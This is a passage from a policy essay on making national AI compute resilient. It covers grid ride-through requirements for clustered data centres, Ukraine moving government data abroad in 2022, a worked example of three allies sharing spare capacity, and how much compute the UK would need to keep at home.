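Data centres built close together are easier to guard and maintain than scattered ones, and grid engineers can plan for a few known locations. Governments can keep many of these benefits while limiting how much demand can disappear after a single fault and requiring essential services to keep their backup outside the zone. They could also make a fast permit conditional on ride-through equipment, which keeps a data centre connected during brief grid disturbances. Installing it at the start would cost less than adding it later.

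### Spreading compute among allies

A country can further reduce the risks its data centres share by keeping copies of its data abroad. In February 2022, days before Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine changed its law so that government data could move to cloud services outside the country. Once records were copied abroad, a missile strike on a data centre in Kyiv could no longer destroy the only copy, so a policy of keeping all data at home would have made Ukraine less resilient.

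Allies can also share the cost of spare compute. Suppose three countries each need 100 MW of IT power for essential AI services. If each built a complete backup at home, they would have to build 600 MW in total. If each instead built 150 MW and agreed to lend the others its spare 50 MW in an emergency, they would have to build only 450 MW. If one country then lost all its data centres, it could still get 100 MW from the other two.

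This arrangement works only if the countries do not have emergencies at the same time. It could fail if a cyberattack hit software that all three use, or if the undersea cables between them were damaged. As with any shared compute, the countries would also have to trust each other to keep the agreement. Regular exercises would help, especially if each country had to run its hospitals' AI services from an ally's data centre for one day a year. The models and data must be in the ally's data centre before an emergency, or the countries will be in the same position as South Korea, which had somewhere to rebuild but little ready to take over.

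Some compute still needs to stay in the country, because hospitals and emergency services have to work even if every foreign connection fails. The amount may be small. Doubling DSIT's 2030 estimate for the UK's public sector, to allow for a complete domestic backup, gives at most 0.4 GW, less than a tenth of the 6 GW target. Private companies that provide essential services would add to this, but ministers can't say how much until they identify those services.
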